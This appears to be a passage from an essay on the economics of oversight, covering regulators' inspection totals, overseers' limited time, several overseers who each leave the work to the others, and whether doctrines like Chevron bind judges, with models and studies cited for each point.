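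A regulator that oversees many firms can also publish its total number of inspections. In the example, it could announce 69 visits a year to a pool of 1,000 compliant firms. The public could then check that it made all 69, even though no firm could predict its own visit. EPA's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021. Wagner and Knoepfle point out that this is much harder in an industry with a few large companies, such as aircraft manufacturing. The total also doesn't prove that the regulator chose firms at random. It could reach 69 by always visiting the nearest firms, though people could eventually spot the pattern in the published names.

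### Keeping time in reserve

When an overseer with a fixed staff corrects one agent's work, it can weaken its threat to correct the next agent's. Suppose it has time to correct one piece of bad work this month, and two agents report to it in turn. If it has already used that time, the second agent shirks and the overseer loses 5. If the overseer would lose only 4 from the first agent's shirking, it will let that pass to keep the second agent in line. The first agent knows this and shirks. If the overseer would instead lose 6, it would step in, so the first agent works and the overseer still has its time when the second agent reports. It therefore helps to review the most important work first.

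Strayhorn, Carrubba and Giles (2016), in *Time constraints and the opportunity costs of oversight*, model this choice for a principal with many agents. They find a tension between holding resources back, which preserves the threat of an audit, and using them, which improves policy directly. Under some conditions, the principal should spend less of its time on monitoring when it is in conflict with its agents more often. An overseer that seldom investigates may therefore be conserving resources rather than neglecting its job.

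### Several overseers

Adding overseers doesn't reliably make checking more credible, because each may leave the work to the others. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, shows that this can happen even when the overseers want the same thing from the agent. The overseers are two legislative committees. Either can pay for an audit of an agency's costs, and both committees learn the result.

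Suppose learning the agency's costs is worth 20 to each of two committees, and an audit costs the committee that runs it 4.9 and succeeds half the time. If one committee audits, a second audit raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%. That is worth 5 to the second committee, so both audit. Now suppose better methods raise the success rate of each audit to 60%. A second audit would add only 24 percentage points, worth 4.8 to the second committee, so only one committee audits. The chance of learning the agency's costs falls from 75% to 60%, and the committees' joint gain after audit costs falls from 20.2 to 19.1.

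Neither committee counts the benefit to the other when it decides whether to audit. In Gailmard's model, committees also get some rewards they don't have to share, such as publicity for exposing waste, and at some audit costs they check as much as is best for them jointly. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson suggest using several overseers with different expertise, but this may have the same problem if the overseers share what they find.

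Disagreement among the overseers changes the problem but doesn't solve it. In *Decentralized legislative oversight of bureaucratic policy making* (King, Gailmard and Wood, 2023), committees with similar aims again leave the work to each other. Committees with opposed aims do too much, which King and colleagues call "dueling oversight", and their efforts largely cancel out. Reorganizing one chamber of Congress wouldn't easily fix either problem, because committees in both chambers oversee the same agencies.

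### Can a legal standard bind judges?

Courts try to bind themselves with doctrine. Hard look review amounts to a promise to overturn badly explained rules, and *Chevron* deference was a promise not to overturn an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may treat the agency's view with "respect". An agency starting work on a rule therefore can't be sure that current doctrine will still be in force when a court reviews the rule.

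Even while a doctrine is in force, judges may not follow it closely. Under *Chevron*, judges were to ask first whether the statute was clear and defer only if it wasn't, so a judge who disliked an agency's reading could find the statute clear. In 1951, long before *Chevron*, Kenneth Culp Davis, who wrote a treatise on administrative law, observed that the Supreme Court sometimes applied its earlier approach to deference and sometimes did not.

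The broadest evidence on this point is the 2026 study of about 500,000 federal decisions, which found no consistent link between deference doctrines and agencies' success in court. After law students had labelled several hundred examples, the study used language models to pick out about 28,000 cases that depended on an agency's reading of a statute and to classify who won. Earlier studies often looked only at cases that cited *Chevron*, which can mislead because judges have some choice about what to cite. If judges cited *Chevron* only when they were going to uphold the agency, agencies would win every case that cited it even if it had no influence. The new study includes cases regardless of what they cite, but bolder behaviour by agencies could still hide an effect.

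Cass (2026), in *Stability Within the Judicial Review Pendulum*, reaches a similar view of the Supreme Court by reading its leading cases. Cass finds that what the Court does depends less on the standard it announces than on whether the dispute is about what a law means or how an agency has carried it out. Cass considers the pendulum swings that lawyers often describe, from hard look review in the 1970s to *Chevron* in 1984 and back with *Loper Bright*, largely "more apparent than real".

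Cass thinks that announced standards affect lower courts more than they affect the Supreme Court. There is good reason to expect this, since higher courts can reverse lower ones but nobody can reverse the Supreme Court. A judge who dislikes being reversed faces something like the agent's reversal penalty. However, the Supreme Court hears too few cases to correct most departures from its standards, and the study of 500,000 decisions found no consistent effect in the federal appeals courts either. For *Chevron*'s effect on lower courts, Cass cites work by Barnett and Walker, but their sample consists of cases that refer to *Chevron*, so it has the same problem of selective citation.

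Workload may influence judges more than doctrine does. In 2002, federal appeals courts began to receive a surge of cases from one federal agency, and the caseload at two of the courts rose by more than 40%. Those two courts then began overturning trial courts less often in ordinary civil cases unrelated to the agency. Like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded overseer, a court that lacks time can credibly promise to defer to trial courts.

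The same lack of time makes judges' promise to take a hard look at an agency's rules less credible. If capacity matters more than doctrine, giving judges more staff gives an agency more reason to write careful rules than giving them a stricter standard of review. The 2026 study proposes to test the role of capacity using the expansion of law clerks in 1930 and of judgeships in 1978.
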